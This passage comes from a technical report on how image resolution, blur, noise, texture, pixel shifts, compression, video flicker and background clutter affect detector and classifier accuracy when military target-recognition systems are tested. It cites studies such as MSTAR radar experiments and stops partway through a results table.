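GSD, the ground sample distance, is the width of ground that one pixel covers. RER, the relative edge response, measures how sharply the image renders an edge, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Statisticians fitted the constants $A_0$ to $A_5$ to ratings by human analysts. Because GSD enters as a logarithm, halving it always raises the rating by the same amount, whether from 4 m to 2 m or from 40 cm to 20 cm. Sharpness and noise interact through the bracketed term, which is close to zero in a clean image and grows with the noise, giving sharpness more weight when the image is noisy.

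The equation is a response surface with three factors and no term for the scene. Designers use it to choose lenses before anyone builds the satellite.

Jaffe and colleagues tested whether its guidance also applies to neural networks. They took 35,000 satellite images of 35 kinds of site, such as racetracks and solar farms, and simulated how cameras with other lenses would have recorded them. A longer focal length makes each pixel cover less ground but spreads the light over more pixels, which increases noise, so the best focal length balances pixel size against noise. For each lens, they trained a network on the simulated images and scored how well it matched pictures of the same kind of site.

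Optical Q expresses the compromise as a ratio that rises as the pixels get finer relative to the blur of the lens. The equation gave the highest rating at a Q of about 0.84, while the networks did best at about 0.48. A designer who followed the equation would have chosen too long a lens for the networks. A network trained only on everyday photographs did best at a Q of 0.83, close to the equation's optimum, but it scored about a fifth as high as networks trained on the satellite images.

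The comparison is old, and most of its experiments had a Q below 1, whereas the equation assumes a Q between 1 and 2. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from using the equation outside its range. The networks also had similar optimal focal lengths, 0.5 m for three of the four designs and 0.6 m for the fourth, and the optimum hardly changed in tests on kinds of site absent from training. This suggests that a few image properties could predict average network performance once the equation is refitted to networks.

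The average combines objects with different best focal lengths, such as 0.3 m for swimming pools and 0.8 m for solar farms. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes pools by their bright blue color, which is still visible with coarse pixels, and solar farms by their grid pattern, which needs finer pixels.

### Detectors retrained at each resolution

In later experiments, pixel size strongly affected detector accuracy. Ciolino and Maddox (2024), in *From Pixels to Planes*, used 8,123 satellite images with 46,459 labeled aircraft of 120 types. They reduced the resolution in steps from 0.3 m to 2.4 m per pixel and trained a new copy of YOLOv8s, a small version of a widely used detector, at each step. Large aircraft remained fairly easy to detect and classify at coarse resolutions. For aircraft with wingspans below 20 m, the detectors lost much of their accuracy once pixels were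 wider than 0.86 m. At 0.86 m per pixel, a 20 m wingspan covers about 23 pixels and a 10 m wingspan about 12.

A pixels-on-target rule predicts this pattern. However, the threshold applies to a demanding task, in which a detector loses credit if it finds an aircraft but gives the wrong one of 120 types. The added errors were mainly wrong types and missed aircraft. The downsampling changed the pixel size without adding the noise or haze of a real camera, so the experiment isolates the effect of resolution but can't compare it with the effects of other factors.

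*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (September 2026) compares resolution with other image properties in ship detection aboard satellites, where there may be no computing power to clean up an image first. The researchers degraded 47 scenes containing more than 24,000 ships by setting the ground sample distance to 1 m or 2 m, blurring the image by up to a chosen amount, and adding noise. They trained three small detectors on each of 26 combinations of blur and noise at both pixel sizes. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of ships found with the share of detections that are correct, over all confidence thresholds.

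Pixel size had the most consistent effect. Increasing it from 1 m to 2 m lowered the average score of YOLOv5s by 6.7 percentage points and that of YOLOX-S by 5.0, and both detectors did worse at 2 m in every matched comparison. The third detector, NanoDet, also did worse in nearly all of them. Moderate noise had a much smaller effect. At 1 m, cutting the signal-to-noise ratio to a fifth changed each detector's score by little more than one point, and two of the three scores went up.

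Severe blur and noise behaved differently. The table shows scores in percent for a baseline image, the most severe blur and noise separately, and the two together. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what the combined score would be if the two losses added up.

| Detector and pixel size | Baseline | Severe blur | Severe noise | Both | Both, if losses added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
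| YOLOv5s, 1 m | 38.3 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 23.0 | 27.5 |
| YOLOX-S, 1 m | 33.6 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 25.1 | 27.5 |
| NanoDet, 1 m | 27.1 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 21.4 |
| YOLOv5s, 2 m | 32.0 | 25.6 | 22.7 | 16.6 | 16.3 |
| YOLOX-S, 2 m | 30.1 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 16.8 | 22.6 |
| NanoDet, 2 m | 24.6 | 22.9 | 19.3 | 13.1 | 17.6 |

In five of the six rows, the combination did 1.3 to 5.8 points more damage than the separate effects added together. Human observers show a similar interaction. Aleva and Kuperman found in 1997 that blur and noise together hurt performance much more than either alone.

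The size of each effect depends on the detector. At 2 m, severe blur lowered YOLOv5s's score by 6.4 points and the other two detectors' scores by less than 2. For YOLOv5s at 2 m, the losses were additive. A response surface fitted to one detector would therefore mislead a buyer of another, even with the same three factors and the same ships.

The smaller differences in the table may be chance. The researchers trained each detector only once per setting, and scores sometimes rose when the noise increased. For example, NanoDet at 1 m gained 3.8 points between two neighboring settings. Given swings of that size, an interaction of 1.3 points means little, while those of 4.5 points or more are somewhat more convincing.

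All three of these image-quality studies retrained the network for every condition, so their results measure how much useful information remains in images of a given quality for a network trained on such images. This is useful to someone designing a satellite, but a military tester usually needs to know how a detector with fixed weights will perform at target sizes and in conditions that its developers may not have included in the training data.

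### One person at three distances

*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without retraining them. The benchmark builds on a European standard for surveillance cameras, known as DORI after its four levels: detection, observation, recognition and identification. The standard sets a minimum number of pixels per meter at the target for each level, from 25 for detection to 250 for identification. Like Johnson's cycle counts, these minimums describe what a human viewer needs.

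The researchers rendered artificial scenes with a single person in a desert, in an open field or on a wharf, through a simulated security camera. They placed the camera at 5.4, 10.8 and 23 m, which gives 187.5, 93.8 and 43.8 pixels per meter. They varied the light, viewing angle and pose separately, and tested the detector YOLO11x alongside 17 vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. All the models were released in 2024 or 2025. The daytime results for some of them, as the percentage of correct answers to whether a person is visible, were:

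| Model | 5.4 m | 10.8 m | 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95 | 85 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 96 | 74 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 80 |
| InternVL3, 1 billion parameters | 100 | 100 | 95 |

In each row, accuracy falls or holds steady as the person gets smaller, so apparent size ranks the difficulty correctly. But accuracy at 43.8 pixels per meter ranges from 53 to 95 percent across the rows. A curve for these models would need a separate $N_{50}$ for each one, and we couldn't predict it from the number of parameters, since the smaller InternVL3 did better than the larger.

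The low accuracy is more surprising than the order of the results. At 23 m, a person 1.8 m tall is still about 79 pixels high in the camera's image. By Johnson's count, a human observer should detect such a figure almost every time, yet YOLO11x was right in only about half the daytime images. This may be partly because YOLO models normally shrink an image to 640 pixels across before processing it, which for this camera would leave the person about 26 pixels high. A pixels-on-target figure for a network should therefore refer to the image after any resizing, and the camera's data sheet doesn't give the resized dimensions.

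Light affected the score as much as distance did. At 5.4 m, YOLO11x scored 95 percent by day and 63 percent at night. Time of day is an ordinary factor in a test plan, so this result supports describing the inputs with a short list of factors, provided the list includes more than apparent size.

Some of the benchmark's best scores should be read with caution. Gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google, scored 100 percent by day at all three distances. At night at 5.4 m, its accuracy was 93 percent, but its macro-F1, which weights the "yes" and "no" cases equally, was only 51. A model that nearly always answers "yes" would produce such scores, because most of the images contain a visible person. Such a model can easily reach a probability of detection close to 100 percent, and a tester then cannot use pixels on target to learn about its errors.

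### Ranges absent from the training data

The US Army's night vision laboratory recorded infrared video of real vehicles at military distances for developers of target-recognition software. Researchers usually call the collection the DSIAC dataset, after the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center. Vehicles drove in a circle in the desert while a thermal camera filmed them for a minute at a time, by day and by night, at distances from 1 to 5 km in steps of 500 m.

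In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained two detectors, the standard YOLOv5s and a version modified for small targets, on frames of four of the vehicles at 1.0 to 2.5 km. Both reached a mean average precision of more than 99 percent on other frames from the same distances. At 3 km, mean average precision was 26 percent for the standard detector and 38 percent for the modified one.

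A vehicle looks only a sixth smaller at 3 km than at 2.5 km. Over the same step, Johnson's curve drops from 62 percent recognition to 46 percent for the 2.3 m vehicle and the camera in the earlier example. The measures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but no smooth curve of apparent size would lead a tester to expect near-perfect scores to fall to about a third within 500 m.

Safdar and colleagues suggest that the targets were too small, that they had lost structure and that the clutter had changed. Size can't be the whole explanation, because they trained the modified detector on images randomly resized by up to 30 percent, which makes some vehicles filmed at 2.5 km as small as they would be at about 3.6 km. The training images therefore included targets of the right size, although shrinking an image doesn't reproduce the blur and lost heat contrast of a real target at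 longer range.

Results for individual vehicles also suggest that size alone doesn't explain detection performance. At 3 km the modified detector scored 62 percent on the T-72 tank, 39 percent on a sport utility vehicle and 16 percent on a pickup truck. The tank is the largest and probably the hottest. The two civilian vehicles are much closer in size to each other than to the tank, yet the detector scored more than twice as high on the sport utility vehicle as on the pickup.

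The near-perfect scores at the training distances may be as misleading as the low scores at 3 km. The collection has one video for each vehicle, distance and time of day, so the training and test frames came from the same one-minute recordings. At 30 frames per second, a test frame can be almost identical to a training frame. The 3 km videos were separate recordings that differed from the training videos in more than distance, including the vehicle's position, the ground behind it and the temperature.

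Range and novelty are therefore confounded in this experiment. To separate them, a tester could film the same vehicles at 2.5 km on ground that doesn't appear in the training videos. A similar drop in accuracy there would mean that the errors came more from the new scene than from the extra 500 m.

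## Surface texture and small pixel changes

The number of pixels on target measures how large a vehicle appears, but not what its surface looks like. Two T-72 tanks at the same range cover the same number of pixels, even if one has fresh green paint and a hot engine while the other has dried mud, camouflage netting and a cold engine. A thermal camera would record very different patterns for the two, yet both are at the same level of the factor "target type". If the testers have only one T-72 and one truck, paint is confounded with type, so the fitted effect of type includes the effect of paint.

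Many detectors use a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image to find local patterns and combines them in later layers. Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the label, and a patch of surface is often enough to identify an object, as wrinkled gray skin is for an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured how accurately networks can classify images from such patches alone, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without relating one patch to another, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70 percent of the photographs, compared with 93 percent for an ordinary network.

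*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes networks that had learned to associate waffled surfaces with waffle irons and, more oddly, polka dots with shower curtains. A detector trained on photographs of one army's tanks could similarly learn to associate tanks with that army's camouflage pattern, and a tester who never varies the paint wouldn't find out.

### The shape of one object and the texture of another

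Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. Using software that repaints one picture in the style of another, they made 1,280 hybrids, such as a cat with elephant skin, from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures in 16 categories. Four CNNs and a group of volunteers then named the category of each hybrid. The resulting score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

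where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. The volunteers had a shape bias of 96 percent, compared with 43 percent for AlexNet, 31 for GoogLeNet, 22 for ResNet-50 and 17 for VGG-16.

The preference depended on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The network's shape bias rose from 22 to 81 percent.

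They also tried the idea on Faster R-CNN, a detector that builds on a classifier's learned filters. Its mean average precision was 70.7 percent with filters trained on ordinary photographs and 75.1 percent with filters trained on both ordinary and repainted ones. Filters trained only on repainted images had a shape bias of 81 percent, but the detector's precision with them was 70.6 percent. The gain may therefore come from more varied training images rather than from shape bias.

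The hybrids favor texture in one respect, because the repainting covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture fell in proportion as the background was faded to white. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports a similar shift towards shape in every network tested, one of which reached a shape bias of nearly 100 percent once the background texture was gone.

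Many hybrids are also hard to recognize by either shape or texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let CNNs choose from their full set of categories instead of a preselected few. On average, the networks named the shape in 4 percent of the hybrids and the texture in 21 percent. The shape-bias formula leaves out the hybrids for which a network names neither. A network that names 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures therefore gets the same shape bias, 80 percent, as one that names 80 percent of the shapes and 20 percent of the textures.

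Kim and colleagues replaced the hybrids with images that contain only one cue. They removed the texture from objects such as clocks and hourglasses, and the shape from objects such as strawberries and brain coral. On average, CNNs recognized 46 percent of the shapes and 63 percent of the textures. Under the new score, a network gets full credit if the right category is its first choice, half if it is the second, a third if it is the third, and so on. By this score, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's preference, compared with 0.77 on the hybrids. The even split partly reflects the design, since Kim and colleagues chose categories that people and networks recognize easily from one cue, and few military vehicles have such a distinctive shape or texture.

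### Removing one cue at a time

A network that follows texture whenever cues conflict might still recognize most ordinary objects without it. To measure how much recognition depends on each cue, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up an object's outline, and a 6-by-6 grid breaks up its parts too. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed color by converting the image to gray. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change.

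| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mostly on local shape, though modern training can reduce this dependence. But the treatments were not equally severe. By their own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

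Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They suppressed texture with blur and shape by warping the image, each at many strengths, and estimated how much each setting blurred the distinctions between categories. To do so, they described every image with a fixed set of patterns that does not depend on the networks under test. If $J$ is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, the damage is

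$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

so a value of 0 means that the categories are as distinct as before. At equal damage, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they depend more on texture.

Matching the damage doesn't fully explain why this ranking differs from the earlier one. Jiang and colleagues also report unmatched results for one typical setting of each treatment. In those results, blur was already more harmful than warping for four of the five CNNs. ResNet-50 kept 64 percent of its accuracy under blur and 72 percent under warping. Replacing the shuffle with a less destructive warp therefore probably accounts for part of the reversal. Blur also removes fine edges, so the experiment measures dependence on fine detail more than on texture alone.

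The size of the losses matters more to a tester than the ranking. Across the two studies, CNNs lost between about 8 and 36 percent of their accuracy when images were smoothed or blurred. Vision transformers, which compare patches from all over the image, generally lost less. Human observers lost only 2 percent under smoothing, so an officer who judges the mud on a tank harmless may be wrong about how it affects the detector.

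Both kinds of experiment are relevant to a tank in the field. Mud hides the surface texture that the network learned, much as smoothing does. Netting that resembles foliage adds the texture of something else, as the hybrids do. A network could recognize the tank in one of these cases but not the other.

Burgert and colleagues also trained networks on aerial and satellite pictures and found that these networks depended on texture much more than networks for everyday photographs did. Many of the categories, such as fields and residential areas, are themselves close to textures, so the result may not apply to vehicles seen from above.

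The hybrid and suppression results all come from classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Detectors often start from a classifier's filters and could share its weaknesses, but they also learn from boxes that follow an object's outline. The few results on detectors are mixed. *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection* (2024) describes training detectors to ignore texture. On metal industrial parts, this raised Faster R-CNN's score by 11 percent and lowered RetinaNet's by 8 percent. With better-tuned variation in the training images, Faster R-CNN's score rose by 0.9 percent and RetinaNet's by 6.5 percent.

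Distance should limit the effect of texture. At 2 km, the vehicle in the earlier example is 11.5 pixels high, so the image can't show the weave of a net, although large patches of paint or heat remain visible. Paint might therefore matter at 500 m but hardly at all at 4 km. Testers can estimate how the effect of paint changes with range only if the test plan varies the paint.

### One-pixel shifts

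Some changes are too small for anyone to put in a test plan. If each pixel of a camera covers 0.1 milliradian, turning the camera by that angle moves the scene sideways by one pixel. This can change a CNN's output because most CNNs reduce the resolution between layers. Suppose a layer keeps the larger value of each pair, so it turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 0. Shifting the row by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which the layer turns into 0, 1, 1, doubling the width of the bright spot. After a shift of two pixels, the layer's output is 0, 0, 1, which is the original pattern moved over by one place. In a test on handwritten digits, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows that accuracy peaks whenever the shift matches the layer's step (two pixels in the example above).

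In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) measured how small image shifts affect object detectors. They made four copies of each of 5,000 everyday photographs, offset by at most one pixel in each direction, and selected the copies that gave the best or worst overall score. RetinaNet's average precision, counting a 50 percent overlap as a hit, was 56.7 percent on the original images, 59.0 on the best copies and 53.9 on the worst. The gap between best and worst was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. Blurring the internal signals before each reduction in resolution narrowed Faster R-CNN's gap to 4.6 points.

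Always choosing the worst shifted copy exaggerates what a tester would see. The original score was roughly midway between the extremes, so gains and losses nearly cancel when averaged. On a test range, targets fall at arbitrary positions on the pixel grid, which randomizes the shift. One-pixel shifts therefore add variation within a cell, but they shouldn't bias its miss rate or make that rate differ in another desert, so a short factor list loses little by omitting them.

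Those detectors date from 2019 or earlier, and the newer measurements of one-pixel shifts are on classifiers. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested DINOv2, a vision transformer that many other systems are built on. A random one-pixel shift changed its label for 2.4 percent of images, and the worst one-pixel shift did so for 6.5 percent. Its internal description of the image was less stable. For 38 percent of images, some one-pixel shift changed which of 1,300 pictures of the same category the description matched most closely. Because those pictures all belong to one category, a new match may make no difference to a detector.

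Strict scoring can also make a detector look more sensitive than it is. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, moved the predicted boxes by one pixel without changing the images. Mean average precision fell by 8.4 percent overall and by 23.1 percent for small objects. A 10-by-10 box that is off by one pixel both across and down shares 81 pixels with the true box, out of the 119 that the two cover together, an overlap of 68 percent. That counts as a hit at a 50 percent threshold but a miss at 75 percent, even though the detector has found the object.

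### Resizing and compression

A detector's results also depend on the software between the camera and the network. *SysNoise* (2023) trained detectors with one set of routines and ran them with others, as happens when a developer and a customer use different chips. Changing the routine that decodes image files lowered the main Faster R-CNN's mean average precision, originally 37.4 percent, by 0.02 points. Changing the resizing method lowered it by 1.1 points on average and 3.2 at worst. All the changes together, including different conventions inside the network and for computing the boxes, reduced it by 10.7 points.

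Recent detectors are still sensitive to resizing. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) reports that, on very noisy images, YOLO models did better when each new pixel was an average of all the original pixels it covered than when it was a blend of only the nearest few. The size of the resized image can matter far more than the method. In *Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026), reducing a detector's input from 1,008 to 644 pixels lowered average precision from 70.7 to 65.4 percent for large objects and from 40.3 to 12.4 percent for small ones. Testers can keep the resizing method and image size constant by using the same hardware and software as the fielded system, and can repeat some runs after an update.

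Compression is harder to hold constant, because a drone that sends video by radio may have to compress it more when the link is weak. Zhang, Sleder and colleagues compressed images from a car's cameras and ran a detector on them in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (2026). Average precision fell steadily for every class, most for pedestrians and motorcycles, though the test used only 81 samples. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that bicycles became nearly undetectable in low-quality video compressed with the H.265 standard.

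Losing detail does not always make detection worse. In *A PPO-Based Bitrate Allocation Conditional Diffusion Model for Remote Sensing Image Compression* (2026), the detector YOLO11s had an average confidence of 0.825 for vehicles in the original drone images and 0.828 after compression. *Saliency Driven Imagery Preprocessing for Efficient Compression* (2026) reports that slight smoothing raised the score for large objects by up to 3.5 percent. The effect depends on the method and the amount of compression, and testers can easily record both for every run.

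### Flicker between video frames

In video, a detector can find an object in one frame and miss it in the next, although a viewer sees no difference. *Albireo* (2026) attributes this flicker to partial occlusion and to changes in light, motion blur or scale that push the confidence score below the threshold.

For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues collected 1,109 video frames, each with about 20 neighboring frames from within a third of a second, and discarded neighbors that looked different to human reviewers. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision fell from 62.8 to 48.8 percent when each frame was replaced with the neighbor it handled worst. Two other detectors lost 12.5 and 15.7 points.

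Part of the loss comes from taking the worst of so many frames. If a detector missed 5 percent of frames independently, it would miss at least one frame in 64 percent of 20-frame sequences. A planner therefore has to decide before testing whether a hit means detection in a single frame, in any frame of a pass, or in most of them.

The detectors in that experiment are old, and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) notes that most YOLO benchmarks still use separate images. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. In drone video, between 16 and 29 percent of the labels at the same position in the image changed from one sampled frame to the next. Camera movement explains only some of this. For one network, correcting for it reduced the average change per scene from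 30 to 26 percent.

Testers can measure flicker without knowing where the targets are. *PTC-IoU* (2026) proposes a score for two successive frames:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{C}{S_{t-1} + S_t - C}$$

$S_{t-1}$ and $S_t$ are the total confidence scores in the two frames. $C$ is the sum of the lower of the two scores for each object found in both frames. Suppose a detector finds two cars in one frame, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and only the first car in the next, with a score of 0.7. The persistence is 0.7/(1.7 + 0.7 − 0.7), or about 0.41. A high value doesn't prove that the detections are right, because a system that always gives the same wrong label is perfectly consistent, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out about a similar measure.

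Many systems reduce flicker with a tracker, which keeps an object on its list through short gaps in detection. The tracker in *Albireo* bridges at most two missed detections in a row, because allowing five or eight left boxes where the objects no longer were. It can hide a miss caused by a brief change in the image, but not the misses of a tank whose paint or netting keeps its score below the threshold in every frame.

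## Backgrounds behind the target

The ground around a tank can also keep its score below the threshold. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network trained on a hundred images of a tank parked on gravel and a hundred of a truck parked in a meadow. The network will probably label any vehicle on gravel a tank, because the labels don't indicate which pixels belong to the vehicle, and gravel separates the two sets of images as well as any feature of the tank does. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object.

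Training a detector on boxed targets doesn't rule this out, because a box around a tank includes some ground, and the later layers of a network combine signals from well outside the box.

Most factor lists include terrain, but a label such as desert or woodland is too coarse to cover this problem, as the example of soil and scrub showed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that every scene in a well-known set of radar images is flat grassland, yet the height, density and water content of the plants change how the ground reflects the radar. Peng and colleagues changed only the brightness of the ground in the same images, by 3 decibels, making it about 40 percent brighter or 30 percent darker. Six networks lost between 24 and 73 percentage points of accuracy, although all the versions would count as grassland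 in a test plan.

### Objects moved to new places

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (June 2026) built the benchmark *ContextShift* by changing the background of everyday photographs while keeping the object. They cut the single labeled object, such as a truck, a horse or a chair, out of each of 1,079 photographs and pasted it onto 30 new backgrounds. The backgrounds were scenes without detectable objects, drawn from a collection sorted into 365 kinds of place. Software trimmed a thin rim of the old background from each object, softened its edge, adjusted its brightness by up to 15 percent and blurred it slightly.

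They scored how well an object $o$ fits a place $p$ by how often the two occur together:

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

Here $P(o)$ is the share of images that contain the object, $P(p)$ is the share that show the place, and $P(o,p)$ is the share that do both. Suppose trucks appear in 10 percent of images, quarries in 1 percent, and trucks in quarries in 0.5 percent. If the two were independent, 0.1 percent of images would show trucks in quarries, so the ratio is 5 and the score is 2.32/7.64, or 0.30. The score is 0 when the object and place occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they always occur together, and −1 when they never do. Zlotnikov and colleagues estimated the scores by running a detector over 1.8 million photographs. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

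The test covered five detectors, all at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, YOLO26M does both in one pass, and the other three are transformers. The table shows how the results changed from the original photographs to the new backgrounds.

| Detector | Missed objects | False alarms | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −11% |
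| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −22% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −7% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −13% |
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −19% |

These are relative changes, so a detector that missed 5 percent of objects in the original photographs would miss about 16 percent after a 227 percent rise. Most of this increase does not show up in average precision. Faster R-CNN had the largest rise in misses but one of the smallest losses of average precision. A tester who fixes the threshold and counts hits would notice the increase immediately.

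The fall in false alarms is less informative because the researchers had screened the new backgrounds for objects. The original photographs probably contained more things that a detector could mistake for something else.

Lowering the threshold would recover only some of the missed objects, because for many of them the detector returned no well-placed box with a score of at least 0.01. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that on the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, the number of objects with such a box fell by 22.5 percent, while the scores of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3 percent. The second figure may understate how much confidence fell, because it excludes objects that lost their box, which were probably the harder ones.

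Detection was best on backgrounds of moderate compatibility. The number of objects with a usable box fell by 3.6 percent in the middle fifth and 9.9 percent in the most compatible fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that unlikely places offer few cues that the object is there, and that for very familiar places a detector has learned more specific patterns of light, scale and position, which a pasted object often doesn't match. So a planner can't assume that the most typical terrain for a target is also where detection is easiest.

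### Whether pasting causes the misses

Pasted objects can look unnatural, and a detector might miss them for that reason alone. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in 4,952 unedited photographs. They used a classifier to assign each photograph to a kind of place, then sorted the 36,335 labeled objects into five equal groups by their compatibility with that kind of place. The detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least compatible group than in the middle group, and 8 to 23 percent more in the most compatible group than in the middle group.

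Pasting can't explain these differences, but the objects in the groups may differ in other ways. Books, for example, are highly compatible with libraries, where they are small and overlap, and that could raise the miss rate in the most compatible group. The researchers' explanation for the dip at high compatibility doesn't apply here, because objects in unedited photographs have the right light and scale. The evidence that unlikely backgrounds cause misses is therefore stronger than the evidence about very familiar ones.

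Other checks suggest that pasting is only part of the cause. The pattern was similar under five blending methods, from a crude cutout to heavy smoothing, although the size of the effect varied. When the researchers moved an object to another spot in its own photograph and filled the hole, the detectors missed 16 percent more of the moved objects on average, though YOLO26M missed no more than before. Plain colored backgrounds, which look far less natural than real scenes, raised misses by 13 percent on average. Real scenes raised them by 46 percent in a test based on the same photographs, though that test counted only one object per photograph.

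The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of backgrounds. In one check, the researchers chose backgrounds by how similarly two phrases were spelled, which has nothing to do with how a scene looks. Misses rose by 40 to 126 percent. In another, they chose backgrounds by the raw frequency with which object and place occur together. Misses rose by about 20 percent for two detectors and fell by 2 to 15 percent for the other three. The figure of 227 percent therefore applies to one mix of backgrounds.

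### Radar images with the vehicle hidden

Military researchers have known about background shortcuts for over twenty years from work with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image. SAR works at night and through cloud, so time of day and weather, two of the usual factors, matter less. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. Radar engineers call the speckled return from the surrounding ground "clutter".

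Much of the research uses MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US military collected in the 1990s. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees (the depression angle) and is scored on images taken at 15 degrees. Recent networks get about 99 percent right. But *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the public images come from one location. All the images of one vehicle type often share a background, as Peng and colleagues note, so vehicle type and background are confounded.

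*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces warnings about background clutter to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and co-authors showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) noted in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* that some methods could classify MSTAR images even with the targets hidden. The team avoided this problem by recording 1.7 m models of T-64 and T-72 tanks on a turntable.

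In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on background clutter for six of the ten vehicles. That year, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it classified the vehicles correctly more than 40 percent of the time. Belloni's team later reported that blanking out the clutter cut a trained network's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, while blanking out the vehicle instead cut it to 27 percent.

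That last experiment is hard to interpret because the network had never received an image with a blank area, so the blank itself may have caused errors. Peng and colleagues compared blank ground with real ground taken from other images by the same radar. Accuracy in six networks fell by 55 to 86 points with blank ground and by 48 to 73 points with real ground, and every network lost less with real ground. Blanking therefore exaggerates the effect, but most of the loss remains when real ground is used instead.

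Li and colleagues measured how much each region of an image contributes to a network's score for the correct vehicle. They added the vehicle, the shadow and the background clutter in every possible order and averaged the change in score that each one made, which is its Shapley value. Clutter contributed between 27 and 50 percent of the total in the eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which had the highest test accuracy at 98.2 percent, also had the largest share from clutter.

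Part of the cue was each vehicle's brightness relative to its surroundings, because this ratio differed between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues made the ratios similar for all vehicles, clutter contributed less, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture.

### Background-only and target-only controls

In a November 2026 study, Shaya examined whether newer data and networks have the same problem. The newer data are the ATRNet-STAR images, which Liu and colleagues collected with a radar on a drone. The images show 40 civilian vehicles in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees.

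Shaya trained a recent network, ConvNeXt-Small, separately on three versions of the images: the full image, the background with a black square over the vehicle, and the vehicle with everything outside the square blacked out. Each network was tested on the same version it was trained on, so any black areas in the test images had also appeared in training. The square had a fixed size, because a square fitted to each vehicle would have revealed the vehicle's dimensions. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

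| Test | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
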